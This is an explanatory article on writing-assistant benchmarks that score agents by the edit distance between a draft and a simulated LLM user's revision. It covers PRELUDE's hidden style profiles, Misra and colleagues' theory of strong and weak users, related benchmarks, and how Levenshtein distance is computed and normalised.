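# Simulated Editing Users and Edit-Distance Cost in Interactive Writing Benchmarks

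## Why writing assistants are tested on users who edit

A writing assistant is a program that produces text for a person to use, such as an email made from a few notes or a summary of a long article. Today's assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text the assistant produces is the draft, and the text the person ends up with after any edits is the revision. If the person changes nothing, the two are the same.

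One measure of how well a writing assistant suits its user is how much of the draft the user has to change. Several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) use this measure, with a second language model playing the user. Researchers give this simulated user a hidden profile, a written list of style preferences that the assistant cannot see, and it edits drafts to fit them. The more it edits, the more the assistant is penalized. An assistant that works out the profile should be penalized less over time.

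### Why people edit

A user who is dissatisfied with a draft can edit it or rewrite the prompt and ask again. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, expect users to edit because most people know little about writing prompts and the model's first attempt is usually good enough to repair. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, add that people may leave preferences out of a prompt or may not be aware of having them. For example, a user might delete a draft's closing line without having thought to ask the model to omit it.

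Research on how people use writing assistants partly supports the premise. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on controls for a model's style, reviews some of this research and reports that people without training in AI struggle to write effective prompts, especially when they want to change style or feeling, and fall back on brittle habits and folk theories about the model. But the same review describes writers who revise their intentions and compare several versions, so direct editing is only one of the things people do with a draft.

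When people do edit, their edits can form a large dataset. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) drew on 30,000 medical encounters across more than 50 specialties, in which software drafted the clinical note and the clinician could correct it.

### Edits and paid comparisons

Developers train most assistants on annotators' preferences rather than users' edits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model typically writes two answers to the same request, a hired annotator marks the better one, and training makes similar answers more likely. The annotator has no use for either answer, so the developer has to pay for the judgement and usually check its quality. A user who edits an email is going to send it. As Misra and colleagues stress, that user has a stake in getting it right and produces the feedback in the course of ordinary work.

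An edit can also be used in more ways than a choice between two answers. A model can imitate the revision, learn from a comparison that prefers the revision to the draft, or treat the size of the change as a penalty to reduce. Misra and colleagues show that these uses have different strengths. For instance, if a user stops editing when the text is merely tolerable, imitation teaches the model a mediocre answer, but the comparison still correctly ranks the revision above the draft.

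Edits to clinical notes pose a worse problem. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain something the model could not have known, such as an unwritten observation or an unrecorded conversation. A model trained to imitate such revisions may learn to make things up. In their experiments on partly synthetic hospital summaries, training on the raw revisions did increase unsupported content.

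### One round of the loop

Gao and colleagues describe the interaction as a series of rounds. Each round begins with a context, which is everything the agent has to work from. Suppose a user likes to write to friends informally and without a closing line, and the context is a note that reads "sprained ankle, no hike Saturday, suggest next weekend". The agent writes a draft: "Dear Sam, I hope this message finds you well. I have sprained my ankle and can't hike on Saturday. How about next weekend? Kind regards, Alex". The user changes "Dear" to "Hi" and deletes the sentence of good wishes and "Kind regards" to produce the revision.

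The benchmark defines cost as the edit distance between the draft and the revision, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If it counted whole words instead of tokens, replacing one word and removing nine would give a cost of ten. The agent then learns from the revision. It might record that this user wants plain, informal emails with no closing, and if it writes the next note to a friend that way, the cost falls.

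The simulated user of Gao and colleagues has four profiles for email, one for each kind of occasion. Emails to friends should be informal, conversational and short, with no closing, while a progress report to superiors needs a respectful tone and a professional greeting and closing. Nobody tells the agent which occasion it is writing for, and if it applies what it learned from an email to a friend about hiking to the progress report, the draft will be worse.

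The agent tries to minimize its cumulative cost, which is the sum of its costs over all rounds. Gao and colleagues measure their agents over the same 200 rounds in which they learn, rather than on a separate set of examples as is usual in machine learning, because every use of an assistant yields an edit to learn from. An agent that learns slowly therefore ends with a higher cumulative cost than one that learns quickly, even if both write equally well by the last round.

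Two other agents provide reference points for the total edit-distance cost. An oracle agent, which receives the hidden profile at the start of each round, shows how low the cost can go. A no-learning agent ignores all past edits and shows the cost without personalisation.

### Why researchers simulate the user

Gao and colleagues compared twelve agents, counting the oracle and variants of the same method, on two tasks. They ran each agent three times per task, with 200 rounds per run, which comes to 14,400 drafts for somebody to read and, where necessary, edit.

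For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 online workers to hold 909 conversations with AI assistants. In about half the conversations, the workers were producing a document, and in the rest they were getting help with mathematics. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average and cost around $10,000 in total. Evaluation with their simulated users cost less than 3% as much.

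Tests with people are also hard to repeat. A researcher testing a new agent a year later cannot bring back the same users in the same frame of mind, and different users may rate the same assistant differently. When Dou and colleagues matched workers who had written on the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% of the pairs had rated the interaction differently, and 41.9% were more than one point apart on a ten-point scale. A simulated user can work from the same instructions in every test, as long as the model behind it remains available.

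The main advantage of simulated users for a benchmark about preferences is that their true preferences are known. A real person's preferences can't be looked up, and the person may be unable to describe them. Researchers write the simulated user's list of preferences themselves, so they can compare the agent's guess with it. They also need the list to create an oracle agent, which is given the true preferences.

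Companies seldom release the real edits they collect. Jeong and colleagues had access to one company's notes, but they still had to build a partly synthetic dataset for other researchers because no clinicians' edits to software-drafted notes are public.

### Coactive learning and simulated callers

The design's two parts, learning from corrections and simulating users, both predate today's language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed a theory of learning from corrections in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In coactive learning, a system answers a request *x* with *y*, and the user returns a slightly better answer *ȳ*, which need not be the best one. For example, the user might correct a machine translation or, in effect, correct a search ranking by skipping the top result and clicking the second and fourth. If *U* measures how useful an answer is to the user,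 the system learns only that *U*(*x*, *ȳ*) > *U*(*x*, *y*), not the value of either. It still tries to reduce its regret, the average gap in usefulness between the best possible answers and its own.

Shivaswamy and Joachims's simplest algorithm scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features and offers the answer with the highest score. When the user corrects that answer, the algorithm adds the features of the corrected version to the weights and subtracts those of the original. Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user's utility *U* is also a weighted sum of these features, and that each correction closes at least a fraction *α* of the gap in *U* between the offered answer and the best one. Under these assumptions, they prove that the regret after *T* rounds is at most a constant divided by *α*√*T*.

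The algorithm offers the answer its weights favour, so a correction never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point. Their size can therefore grow only in proportion to √*T*. The weights also contain a running total of what the user has gained by correcting, and that total can grow no faster than the weights do, so the gain per round must shrink towards zero.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's actions point to better answers, using records of 16 students who had searched Google for the answers to ten questions. Human assessors judged rankings rebuilt from the students' clicks to be better than the original rankings for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%.

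This theory does not take into account the size of a correction. Deleting one wrong word may be worth more to a user than rewriting a paragraph, and the algorithm requires only feedback on which version is better. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) considers problems in which an expert can make only small, local improvements, and the learner's objective is instead to minimise the expert's effort over time. Edit cost applies much the same aim to text.

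Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied coactive learning to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They treat the user's edited text as preferred to the model's draft. In ordinary RLHF, the model writes both of the texts being compared, so a user's edits can lead it towards writing it would rarely have produced itself. On a summarisation task, they used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, scoring texts in place of a human reader. It preferred the coactively trained model's summaries to the base model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on ordinary comparisons.

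Tucker and colleagues also simulated human feedback, because real feedback "would be too expensive" for these experiments. Their simulated expert was a language model they had already trained on the task, and its preferences defined what counted as an improvement. The result is good evidence that a model can learn from real improvements, but little evidence of how often people's edits are improvements.

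Simulated users come from research on spoken dialogue systems, programs that help callers book a flight or find a restaurant. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that a system that learns by trial and error needs far more conversations than any recorded collection holds. It also needs replies to moves that no earlier system has tried. A simulated user can supply both in any quantity.

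In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave a simulated caller a random goal, such as finding a bar in the town centre that serves beer. The system had to discover the goal in conversation. It earned 20 points for success and lost one for every turn, so it too was penalized for taking up the user's time. The system trained on about 60,000 simulated dialogues. In 160 conversations with 40 real people, it then recommended a correct venue 145 times.

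### What the cost has to stand for

In PRELUDE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 plays a user who accepts or edits each draft, and the agent tries to describe the user's preferences in words and follow them when it writes. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUME, which is built on the same tasks. In PLUME, the agent and user write separately, and an LLM judge does most of the scoring. Misra and colleagues adapted PRELUDE's tasks to study fine-tuning (further training of the model itself) on a set of past edits before the rounds that count begin.

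A low cumulative edit cost in these tests indicates a benefit to real users only if, among other conditions, the simulated user edits as a real user would. Jeong and colleagues object that PRELUDE's edits are entirely simulated and draw on no data about real editing. Evidence from conversation is mixed. Dou and colleagues found that a model simply told to act as the user was wordier and more polite than people are. Adding detailed profiles of individual users raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants on the document task from 0.55 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that simulated users are unreliable proxies for people in tests of AI agents.

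The edit cost also has to reflect the user's hidden profile, so that it falls as the agent understands the profile better. Gao and colleagues assume that a correct guess about the profile leads to the least possible editing. They acknowledge that this minimum may not be zero, since an agent can apply a preference clumsily and a user can edit inconsistently. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured the connection between understanding the profile and edit cost in PRELUDE and found it weak.

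The edit-distance cost has to track both the effort of editing and the user's satisfaction with the result. Gao and colleagues take a higher edit distance to mean more effort. But a ten-token edit may take a second if the user is deleting a closing line, or ten minutes if the user has to check a claim first. And if a user gives up on a bad draft and sends it unchanged, the cost is zero.

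## How the simulated user is built and decides what to edit

PRELUDE's simulated user consists of GPT-4, nine short lists of style preferences and two prompts. Misra and colleagues kept this basic design but changed the model and how the user applies its preferences.

### Nine sources and nine profiles

In PRELUDE's first task, the agent summarises a news article, a Reddit post, a Wikipedia page, the abstract of a research paper or a film review. In the second, it writes an email from notes, which may be a post about a personal problem, a review of a paper, a tweet about a paper or a summary of a paper. Gao and colleagues take the same number of documents from each source and shuffle them, so a run of 200 rounds includes each kind 40 times in the summary task and 50 times in the email task.

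Each source has one hidden profile, which Gao and colleagues wrote to suit an imagined purpose for that kind of text. For news, the user wants to introduce politics to children, and the profile is "targeted to young children, storytelling, short sentences, playful language, interactive, positive". For Wikipedia, the user is taking notes and wants "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". For film reviews, the user wants the main opinions and prefers "question answering style, direct, concise".

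The user's profile depends only on the document's source. For a document from source *d*, the preference is *f*\* = *F*(*d*), where *F* is a table that matches sources to profiles. The simulated user has access to the source, but the agent has to infer it from the text, for example by recognizing that one document resembles an encyclopedia entry and another a film review. Once the agent can tell the sources apart, it has one fixed profile to learn for each. A real person, by contrast, might want bullet points from one Wikipedia page and a paragraph from the next.

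The imagined purposes have no further role. One news article is about a $2 million diamond robbery, not politics, but the user still wants it retold for young children because it comes from the news source.

### The acceptance check and the edit

When Gao and colleagues simulated an editor by giving GPT-4 the draft and the profile and telling it to revise, the model always made changes, even to drafts that already fitted the profile. With such a user, no agent could bring its edit-distance cost to zero, and the edits to good drafts would teach the agent to fix things that were not wrong.

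Gao and colleagues put an acceptance check before the edit. For a summary, GPT-4 receives the article, the draft and the hidden profile, and answers yes or no to whether the summary is good for a person who would love the profile's style. If it answers yes, the simulated user makes no edits. If it answers no, a second prompt gives GPT-4 the draft and the profile and tells it to revise the text to meet "your style". Emails go through the same two steps, with the notes in place of the article.

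Both prompts concern style. At the first step, GPT-4 has the article and could reject a summary for a factual error, but the question is only about style. The second prompt doesn't include the article or notes. Suppose the draft email has Sunday where the notes have Saturday. The simulated user may well accept the email if the tone is right. If it rejects the email for its tone, it cannot correct the day because it no longer has the notes. Gao and colleagues' general account of editing includes corrections of content, but their simulated user has no reliable way to make them.

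One of the paper's examples shows a complete edit for a film review. The agent, which had no information about the profile, wrote three sentences: the film starts well but becomes confusing because it portrays black magic rituals badly, the male lead is strong although his character comes to a bad end, and the film resembles a mix of *Boomerang* and *Extremities*. The summary was reasonable, but it failed the acceptance check because the profile for film reviews requires questions and answers. At the second step, GPT-4 rewrote it as three questions with answers about the general sentiment, the male lead's performance and the films used for comparison.

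The revision fits the question-and-answer format, but GPT-4 changed more than the format. For example, it replaced "begins promisingly" with "starts off well", which no item in the profile calls for. The text also grew from about 50 words to nearly 90, although the profile includes "concise". A person could have put a question before each of the three sentences without changing them. The acceptance check determines whether the user edits, but nothing limits how much it edits, and every changed token counts against the agent.

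The user's revisions don't always satisfy its own profile either. For Reddit posts, the profile asks for a brief, immersive, emotional narrative in the second person. One draft describes, in about 125 words, a neighbour's cat that visits the writer's garden and the writer's worry about feeding an animal that legally belongs to someone else. The paper prints only the opening of the revision, which already runs to more than 110 words without reaching the food or the legal worry. GPT-4, which simulates the user, made the post immersive but not brief. An agent that learns from this revision would reasonably conclude that the user likes long texts.

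Rewriting without the source can also introduce errors. The draft about the diamond robbery says the store owner's elderly father was injured. In the children's version, the robbers "accidentally" hurt him. Nothing in the draft suggests an accident, and GPT-4 added the word without having the article.

Because the check only lets GPT-4 accept or reject a draft, a small difference between drafts can raise the edit cost from zero to that of a complete rewrite. As the simulated user, GPT-4 edits some of the oracle agent's drafts, even though the oracle is also GPT-4 and writes with the true profile.

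Gao and colleagues judged the edits to be of high quality and cited earlier research in which feedback from language models proved useful. People may still edit the same drafts differently, and *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) compares the two. PLUME avoids excessive editing by having the simulated user write its own text from scratch.

### Strong and weak users

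Misra and colleagues replace GPT-4 with Qwen 3 32B, a smaller open-weight model, and remove the reasoning it writes before its answer. Their texts come from collections of books, bills from US legislatures, abstracts of research papers and full scientific articles. For some tests, they train an agent on the Qwen user's edits and then replace that user with Llama 3.3 70B, to see whether what the agent learned carries over to another user with the same preferences.

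Misra and colleagues' main addition is a second type of user. A strong user edits the draft to fit every item in the hidden profile, much as PRELUDE's user is supposed to do. A weak user picks some items at random and ignores the rest. With the profile for Reddit posts, for example, the weak user might make one draft brief and put it in the second person without adding any emotion, then choose different items for the next draft. They intend the weak user to represent people who prefer to make only small edits at a time.

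The two users have the same ideal draft, because a text that satisfies the whole profile also satisfies any part of it. The strong user's revision is an example of what the agent should write, while the weak user's revision improves on the draft but may still be far from the ideal. The agent would have to combine many of the weak user's revisions to reconstruct the profile. Misra and colleagues collected a separate set of past edits from each user, containing 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. The 200 scored rounds use only the strong user.

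The weak user chooses its edits at random, so over thousands of drafts it will enforce every item in its profile. This makes it more informative than many people who edit little. A person who makes one change per email is more likely to fix whatever is most annoying, such as the greeting, and may never fix the rest. If the agent then learns to write the right greeting and the person stops editing, the agent won't learn the person's other preferences.

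### Edits as random draws

Misra and colleagues also model the user mathematically, without reference to profiles or language models. Let *x* be the context and *y* the draft. The same person might edit the same draft differently on different days, so they treat the revision *y′* as a random draw from a distribution *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*). If the user leaves the draft alone, *y′* = *y*. The expected cost *c*(*x*, *y*) is the average edit distance between *y* and *y′* over this distribution.

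The model compares every agent with a target agent, which keeps the expected cost low without moving too far from the language model that wrote the original drafts. The target agent writes text *y* with a probability proportional to

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(−*c*(*x*, *y*)/β).

Here π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model writes *y*. The number β sets how much the cost matters. When β is small, the target agent strongly favours texts that need little editing, and when β is large, it behaves much like the original model. The best text, *y*\*, is the one the target agent is most likely to write.

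Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about the user. The first is the balance equation:

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*).

Under the first assumption, if the target agent is nine times as likely to write *y′* as *y*, the user must be nine times as likely to edit *y* into *y′* as to edit *y′* into *y*. The second assumption is that the user has at least a minimum chance, γ_min, of producing the best text in a single edit, however bad the draft.

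If two emails differ only in that one ends with "Kind regards" and the other has no closing, the target agent might be nine times as likely to write the one without. In that case, a user who deletes the closing from 90% of the emails that have it must add one to 10% of the emails that lack it. Deleting it from 45% and adding it to 5% would give the same ratio. The balance equation therefore determines which direction the edits favor, and γ_min sets their minimum speed.

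The equation fails for a user who deletes every "Kind regards" and never adds one, because the ratio on the left then has zero in its denominator. The ratio on the right is always finite, since the target agent gives some probability to any text that the original model might write. The equation therefore requires the user to sometimes make a good draft worse. It would also fail with a perfect acceptance check, because the user would never edit a draft that fitted.

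In this two-email case, the problem is slight. If the user adds a closing by mistake once in a thousand emails, a smaller β makes the equation hold again. But an agent can write an enormous number of emails, and a single β has to make the equation hold for every pair of them.

Another difficulty is that the target agent's probabilities depend partly on the original model's habits. Suppose the model signs off with "Thanks" twenty times as often as with "Cheers". The user has no preference and occasionally swaps one for the other, but rarely, and is equally likely to change either one. Two emails that differ only in the sign-off then have the same expected cost, but the target agent is twenty times as likely to write "Thanks". By the balance equation, the user should be twenty times as likely to change "Cheers" to "Thanks" as to do the reverse. A user has no reason to do this, and probably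 doesn't know what the model tends to write.

Misra and colleagues give an example to show that a user can meet both assumptions. The user chooses among *N* possible texts, picking the best one with probability γ_min and otherwise picking any of the *N* at random. The edit distance between any two different texts is the same. Some value of β then satisfies the balance equation. But the draft doesn't affect what this user picks, which makes the example a strange description of editing. If γ_min is 0.8 and *N* is large, the user replaces almost a fifth of perfect drafts with random texts.

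The assumptions are useful because they lead to guarantees about learning. Multiplying out the balance equation gives

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) π\*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) π\*(*y′* | *x*).

If the target agent writes all the drafts, edits from *y* to *y′* are therefore exactly as common as edits from *y′* to *y*. Individual texts change, but the changes cancel out overall, so the revisions have the same distribution as the drafts.

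When any other agent writes the drafts, editing moves the texts closer to the target. Every draft has at least a γ_min chance of becoming the best text, so at least that share of the revisions is the same whichever agent wrote the drafts. Misra and colleagues prove that one edit reduces the distance from the target to at most 1 − γ_min times what it was before. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two agents give to any set of texts. At most 20% of the distance remains if γ_min is 0.8, and at most 90% if it is 0.1.

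The theory uses γ_min to distinguish strong users, who have a high value, from weak users, who have a low one. An agent that imitates a strong user's revisions ends up close to the target, but imitating a weak user's may leave most of the gap in place. The guarantee for learning from comparisons requires the balance equation and does not depend on γ_min. Under this equation, after adjusting for how often the original model writes each of two texts, the one with the lower expected cost is more likely to be the revision than the draft.

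A weak user may not satisfy the second assumption. If this user always ignores at least one item in the profile, a draft that violates every item has no chance of becoming the best text in one edit. The assumption is also hard for people to satisfy. The best text is one exact sequence of words, and a person editing a poor 150-word email must have a fixed chance of producing that sequence, but many would stop once the email was good enough to send.

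### Users who correct in words

Several benchmarks from 2026 also give a simulated user a private profile, but have the user tell the agent what is wrong instead of editing its text. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that plan trips and carry out long tasks on files will apply a correction to later tasks after receiving it once. Each of its three simulated users has a profile that lists preferences, the conditions under which they apply, and their exceptions. PRELUDE's profiles have no such conditions or exceptions within a source.

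Zhou and colleagues' simulated user goes through four steps after each response. It interprets what happened, identifies the preferences that apply, decides whether to object, and looks for violations it missed. If it finds nothing wrong, it stays silent, which corresponds to passing PRELUDE's acceptance check. Otherwise it writes a correction in ordinary language, such as a request to explain the main tradeoffs when recommending an option. It can make at most one correction per question and does not review the agent's second attempt.

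After this learning phase, Zhou and colleagues freeze what the agent has stored and give it new tasks without further corrections. They measure the percentage of questions on which the agent violates at least one applicable preference. Unlike edit cost, this measure ignores how much of an answer the user would have to change. One unwanted sentence counts as much as an answer that needs a complete rewrite, and three violations in one answer count as one.

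Zhou and colleagues tested their simulator on records of five AI researchers working with agents. The test used 357 moments when a researcher corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments when the researcher did not. The simulator objected at about 95% of the first group and stayed silent at 94% of the second. It was less accurate at identifying what the researcher had objected to, recovering the right preference in about 67% of the real corrections.

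These figures would be worse in ordinary use, where people probably correct responses less often than in this sample. If people corrected one response in twenty, a simulator with the same rates would be wrong in slightly more than half of its objections. Even so, this is direct evidence about the decision to intervene, and it suggests that simulating when a person objects is easier than simulating why.

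### Changing preferences, fatigue and hidden knowledge

Gao and colleagues point out that real preferences may change over time or depend on information missing from the context. Their simulated user's preferences do neither. Its profiles stay fixed for all 200 rounds, as do those of Misra and colleagues' users, who vary only in how much of the profile they enforce.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives every simulated user an original and an evolved profile. An agent might learn that a user likes Coke, then find that the same user now prefers Sprite. The user can answer questions before the agent acts and correct it afterwards. On household tasks after the change, agents that could only ask beforehand succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for agents with no memory. The agents that asked beforehand did worse because they relied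 on their old notes and stopped asking, a weakness that a benchmark with fixed profiles cannot reveal.

For their shopping task, Liang and colleagues also used a program instead of the language model to decide whether a purchase is acceptable. The simulated user still answers questions in natural language, but the program compares each feature of the product with the profile and, if the agent chooses wrongly, reports which feature is at fault. This avoids the problem of an over-eager language-model judge, but it works only for preferences that fit into a list of acceptable values, such as "sensor type", and not for ones like "playful language".

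PRELUDE's user also has no memory. Each prompt contains only the current text and profile, so the user treats the two-hundredth overlong draft the same as the first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built users with memory in *Why Bother Me Again?*. They based four users on renamed characters from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and gave each user preferences about things like how much the assistant explains and when it should ask permission. A user's preferences can differ between work and private life.

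These users keep notes on the assistant over 99 sessions, which cover four months of the story. They may note that it tends to explain too much. A user who has corrected the same mistake twice may be more insistent the third time, though a patient character may stay calm. Five scripted events each change one preference. For example, the user might want the assistant to ask for confirmation after one of its actions has an unwelcome result. The user never names a preference and only reacts to what the assistant does, so the agent has to infer preferences from these reactions, just as it does from edits.

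An annoyed user objects more, but a tired one may object less and accept text they would otherwise have rewritten. In an edit-cost benchmark, that would make the agent appear to improve. PRELUDE's simulated user never gets tired, so fatigue cannot explain a fall in its edits.

People also accept some faults and not others. A user might tolerate a formal greeting but insist on removing the closing. PRELUDE's user doesn't rank faults this way. It either accepts the draft or tries to satisfy the whole profile. The weak user leaves some faults in place, but chooses them at random. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark with shopping and travel tasks, comes closer to a compromise. Some of its simulated user's preferences are flexible, but the user reveals its second choice only after the agent reports trouble meeting the first.

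The simulated user in *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) has three preferences about how an agent should help, and works through problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The user builds up an answer from the agent's explanations, but if an explanation violates a preference, the user ignores its content and restates the preference. The number of these reminders measures user effort. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that a real person could still learn from a correct explanation in the wrong style, but they deliberately excluded this so that the results would depend more directly on whether the agent follows the preferences.

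Their user, unlike PRELUDE's, has information that the agent needs. Only the user can see the full problem, and the agent has to ask about it. People who edit often have such information too. Like the clinicians in Jeong and colleagues' data, someone editing an email may know things that aren't available to the software, such as that the recipient has already heard the news. When PRELUDE's user edits a summary, it has less information about the article than the agent that wrote the draft.

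## How the edit cost is calculated

After the simulated user accepts or revises a draft, a short program compares the draft with the final version and returns a number. These two texts are its only inputs, so it has no access to the hidden profile or to the steps the user took in revising.

### Levenshtein distance

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced this measure in 1965, in work on codes that correct transmission errors. The distance is the same in both directions, because a deletion in one direction is an insertion in the other.

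Trying every possible sequence of edits would take far too long. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, gave a method that builds the answer up from the openings of the two texts. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* tokens of the draft and the first *j* tokens of the revision. If one opening is empty, the only option is to delete or insert everything, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Otherwise,

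*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *s* },

where *s* is 0 if token *i* of the draft is the same as token *j* of the revision, and 1 if it is different. The three expressions correspond to deleting the draft's last token, inserting the revision's last token, and pairing the two.

Wagner and Fischer show that there are no other cases by drawing a line from each token that is kept or changed to its place in the new text. The lines may not cross. If the last tokens of the two texts both had lines but were not joined to each other, their lines would cross. So either they are joined to each other or at least one of them has no line.

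Suppose the draft is "Dear Sam I can't hike Saturday" and the user changes it to "Hi Sam can't hike on Saturday". Both texts have six tokens if we count whole words and ignore punctuation. In the table, the draft runs down the side and the revision runs across the top, and each cell gives *D*(*i*, *j*) for the first *i* tokens of the draft and the first *j* tokens of the revision.

| | (empty) | Hi | Sam | can't | hike | on | Saturday |
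|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Dear | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sam | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| I | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| can't | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| hike | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Saturday | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For the cell in the row for "I" and the column for "can't", the program compares three totals. Deleting "I" adds 1 to the 2 in the cell above, and inserting "can't" adds 1 to the 2 in the cell to the left, so both give 3. Substituting "can't" for "I" adds 1 to the 1 in the cell diagonally above and to the left, which gives 2. The program enters 2 because it is the smallest total. In the bottom right corner both words are "Saturday", so the program copies the 3 from the diagonal cell. Tracing the choices back from that corner recovers the three edits: substitute "Hi" for "Dear", delete "I" and insert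 "on". Comparing the texts position by position would find four differences, because deleting "I" shifts the words after it.

The amount of computation grows with the product of the two texts' lengths. Comparing two texts of 300 tokens each requires a table of about 90,000 cells, which a computer fills in almost instantly.

Wagner and Fischer let each operation have its own cost. In a spelling corrector, for example, typing S for A might count for less than typing Y for A, because S is next to A on the keyboard. The writing benchmarks count every operation as one. If a substitution counted as two, like a deletion plus an insertion, the distance would be *m* + *n* − 2*L*, where *m* and *n* are the lengths of the texts and *L* is the length of the longest sequence of tokens they share in the same order. Here that sequence is "Sam can't hike Saturday", so the distance would be 6 + 6 − 8 = 4.

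Because the distance is a minimum, it may differ from the number of edits the user made. A person who tries three greetings before settling on "Hi" adds only one edit to the cost. PRELUDE's simulated user writes out the whole revised text, so there are no individual edits to count.

### Words and pieces of words

Gao and colleagues count tokens with Tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer, which often splits less common words into pieces. Misra and colleagues say they compute edit distance over "sub-tokens", but their experiments use the word tokenizer from NLTK, a Python language-processing toolkit. This tokenizer keeps most words whole and treats punctuation marks as separate tokens.

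The edit count depends on whether the text is split into words or smaller pieces. If a tokenizer splits "heartwarming" into "heart", "warm" and "ing", and the user replaces the word with "nice", that is one edit in words but three in pieces (one substitution and two deletions). Spaces also affect the count, because Tiktoken usually attaches a space to the word after it. "Sam" at the start of a text and "Sam" after a space are therefore different tokens, so deleting "Dear" from "Dear Sam" takes two edits instead of one, since the token for "Sam" must also be replaced.

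Formatting can matter more, since several of the hidden profiles include a preference for it. NLTK's word tokenizer discards line breaks, so splitting a paragraph into separate lines adds nothing to the cost except for any bullet marks. Tiktoken has tokens for line breaks and may use several tokens for a single emoji.

Dividing by a text's length doesn't remove these differences. Suppose a ten-word draft has one word with four pieces and nine words with one piece each, for a total of 13 pieces. Replacing the long word with a short one changes 1/10 of the words and 4/13, or about 31%, of the pieces. Changing only the long word's ending still changes 1/10 of the words, but only 1/13 of the pieces. Costs from PRELUDE and from Misra and colleagues' experiments are therefore in different units even before either is normalised.

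### The smallest and largest possible distance

If the draft has *m* tokens and the revision has *n*, the edit distance Δ satisfies

|*m* − *n*| ≤ Δ ≤ max(*m*, *n*).

The lower bound holds because each insertion or deletion changes the length by one, while a substitution doesn't change it. Getting from *m* tokens to *n* therefore takes at least |*m* − *n*| insertions or deletions. The upper bound holds because the program can substitute tokens until it reaches the end of the shorter text, then insert or delete the rest. This takes at most as many edits as the longer text has tokens.

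The distance equals the lower bound when the user only deletes or only inserts, and the upper bound when the two texts share no tokens. When GPT-4 turned the film review into questions and answers, the text grew by about 40 words, so the distance had to be at least about 40 words, however much of the draft GPT-4 kept.

Levenshtein distance gives a high edit count when text is moved. Suppose a draft consists of two 50-token paragraphs with no tokens in common, and the user swaps them. A person would cut one paragraph and paste it after the other, but Levenshtein distance counts 50 deletions and 50 insertions, for a total of 100 edits.

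No sequence of fewer than 100 edits is enough. Any token of the second paragraph that stays in place has 50 more tokens before it in the draft than in the revision, and 50 fewer after it. By the lower bound, each side needs at least 50 edits. The same argument works for the first paragraph, and if no token stays in place, all 100 have to change. The total would be lower if the paragraphs shared some words, or if one were short. Moving a 50-token paragraph past a ten-token one takes at most 20 edits, since the program can move the short one instead. Some distances count moving a block as one operation, but neither benchmark uses such a distance.

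### Raw and normalised costs

PRELUDE's main measure is the raw sum of the edit distances over all rounds. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues also divide each distance by the length of the longer text. (The printed formula divides by the draft's length alone, but the accompanying explanation specifies the longer text.) Misra and colleagues divide by the draft's length and report the average over the 200 rounds.

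The same 20 edits can produce quite different costs:

| Edit | Edit distance | Divided by longer text | Divided by draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-token draft rewritten as 20 new tokens | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 20-token draft rewritten as 5 new tokens | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 tokens added to a 20-token draft | 20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 tokens replaced in a 200-token draft | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The edit distance is never greater than the length of the longer text, so dividing it by that length gives at most 1. Dividing by the draft's length can give more than 1, but only if the revision is longer than the draft. Otherwise, no text is longer than the draft, so both methods divide by the same length and give the same result.

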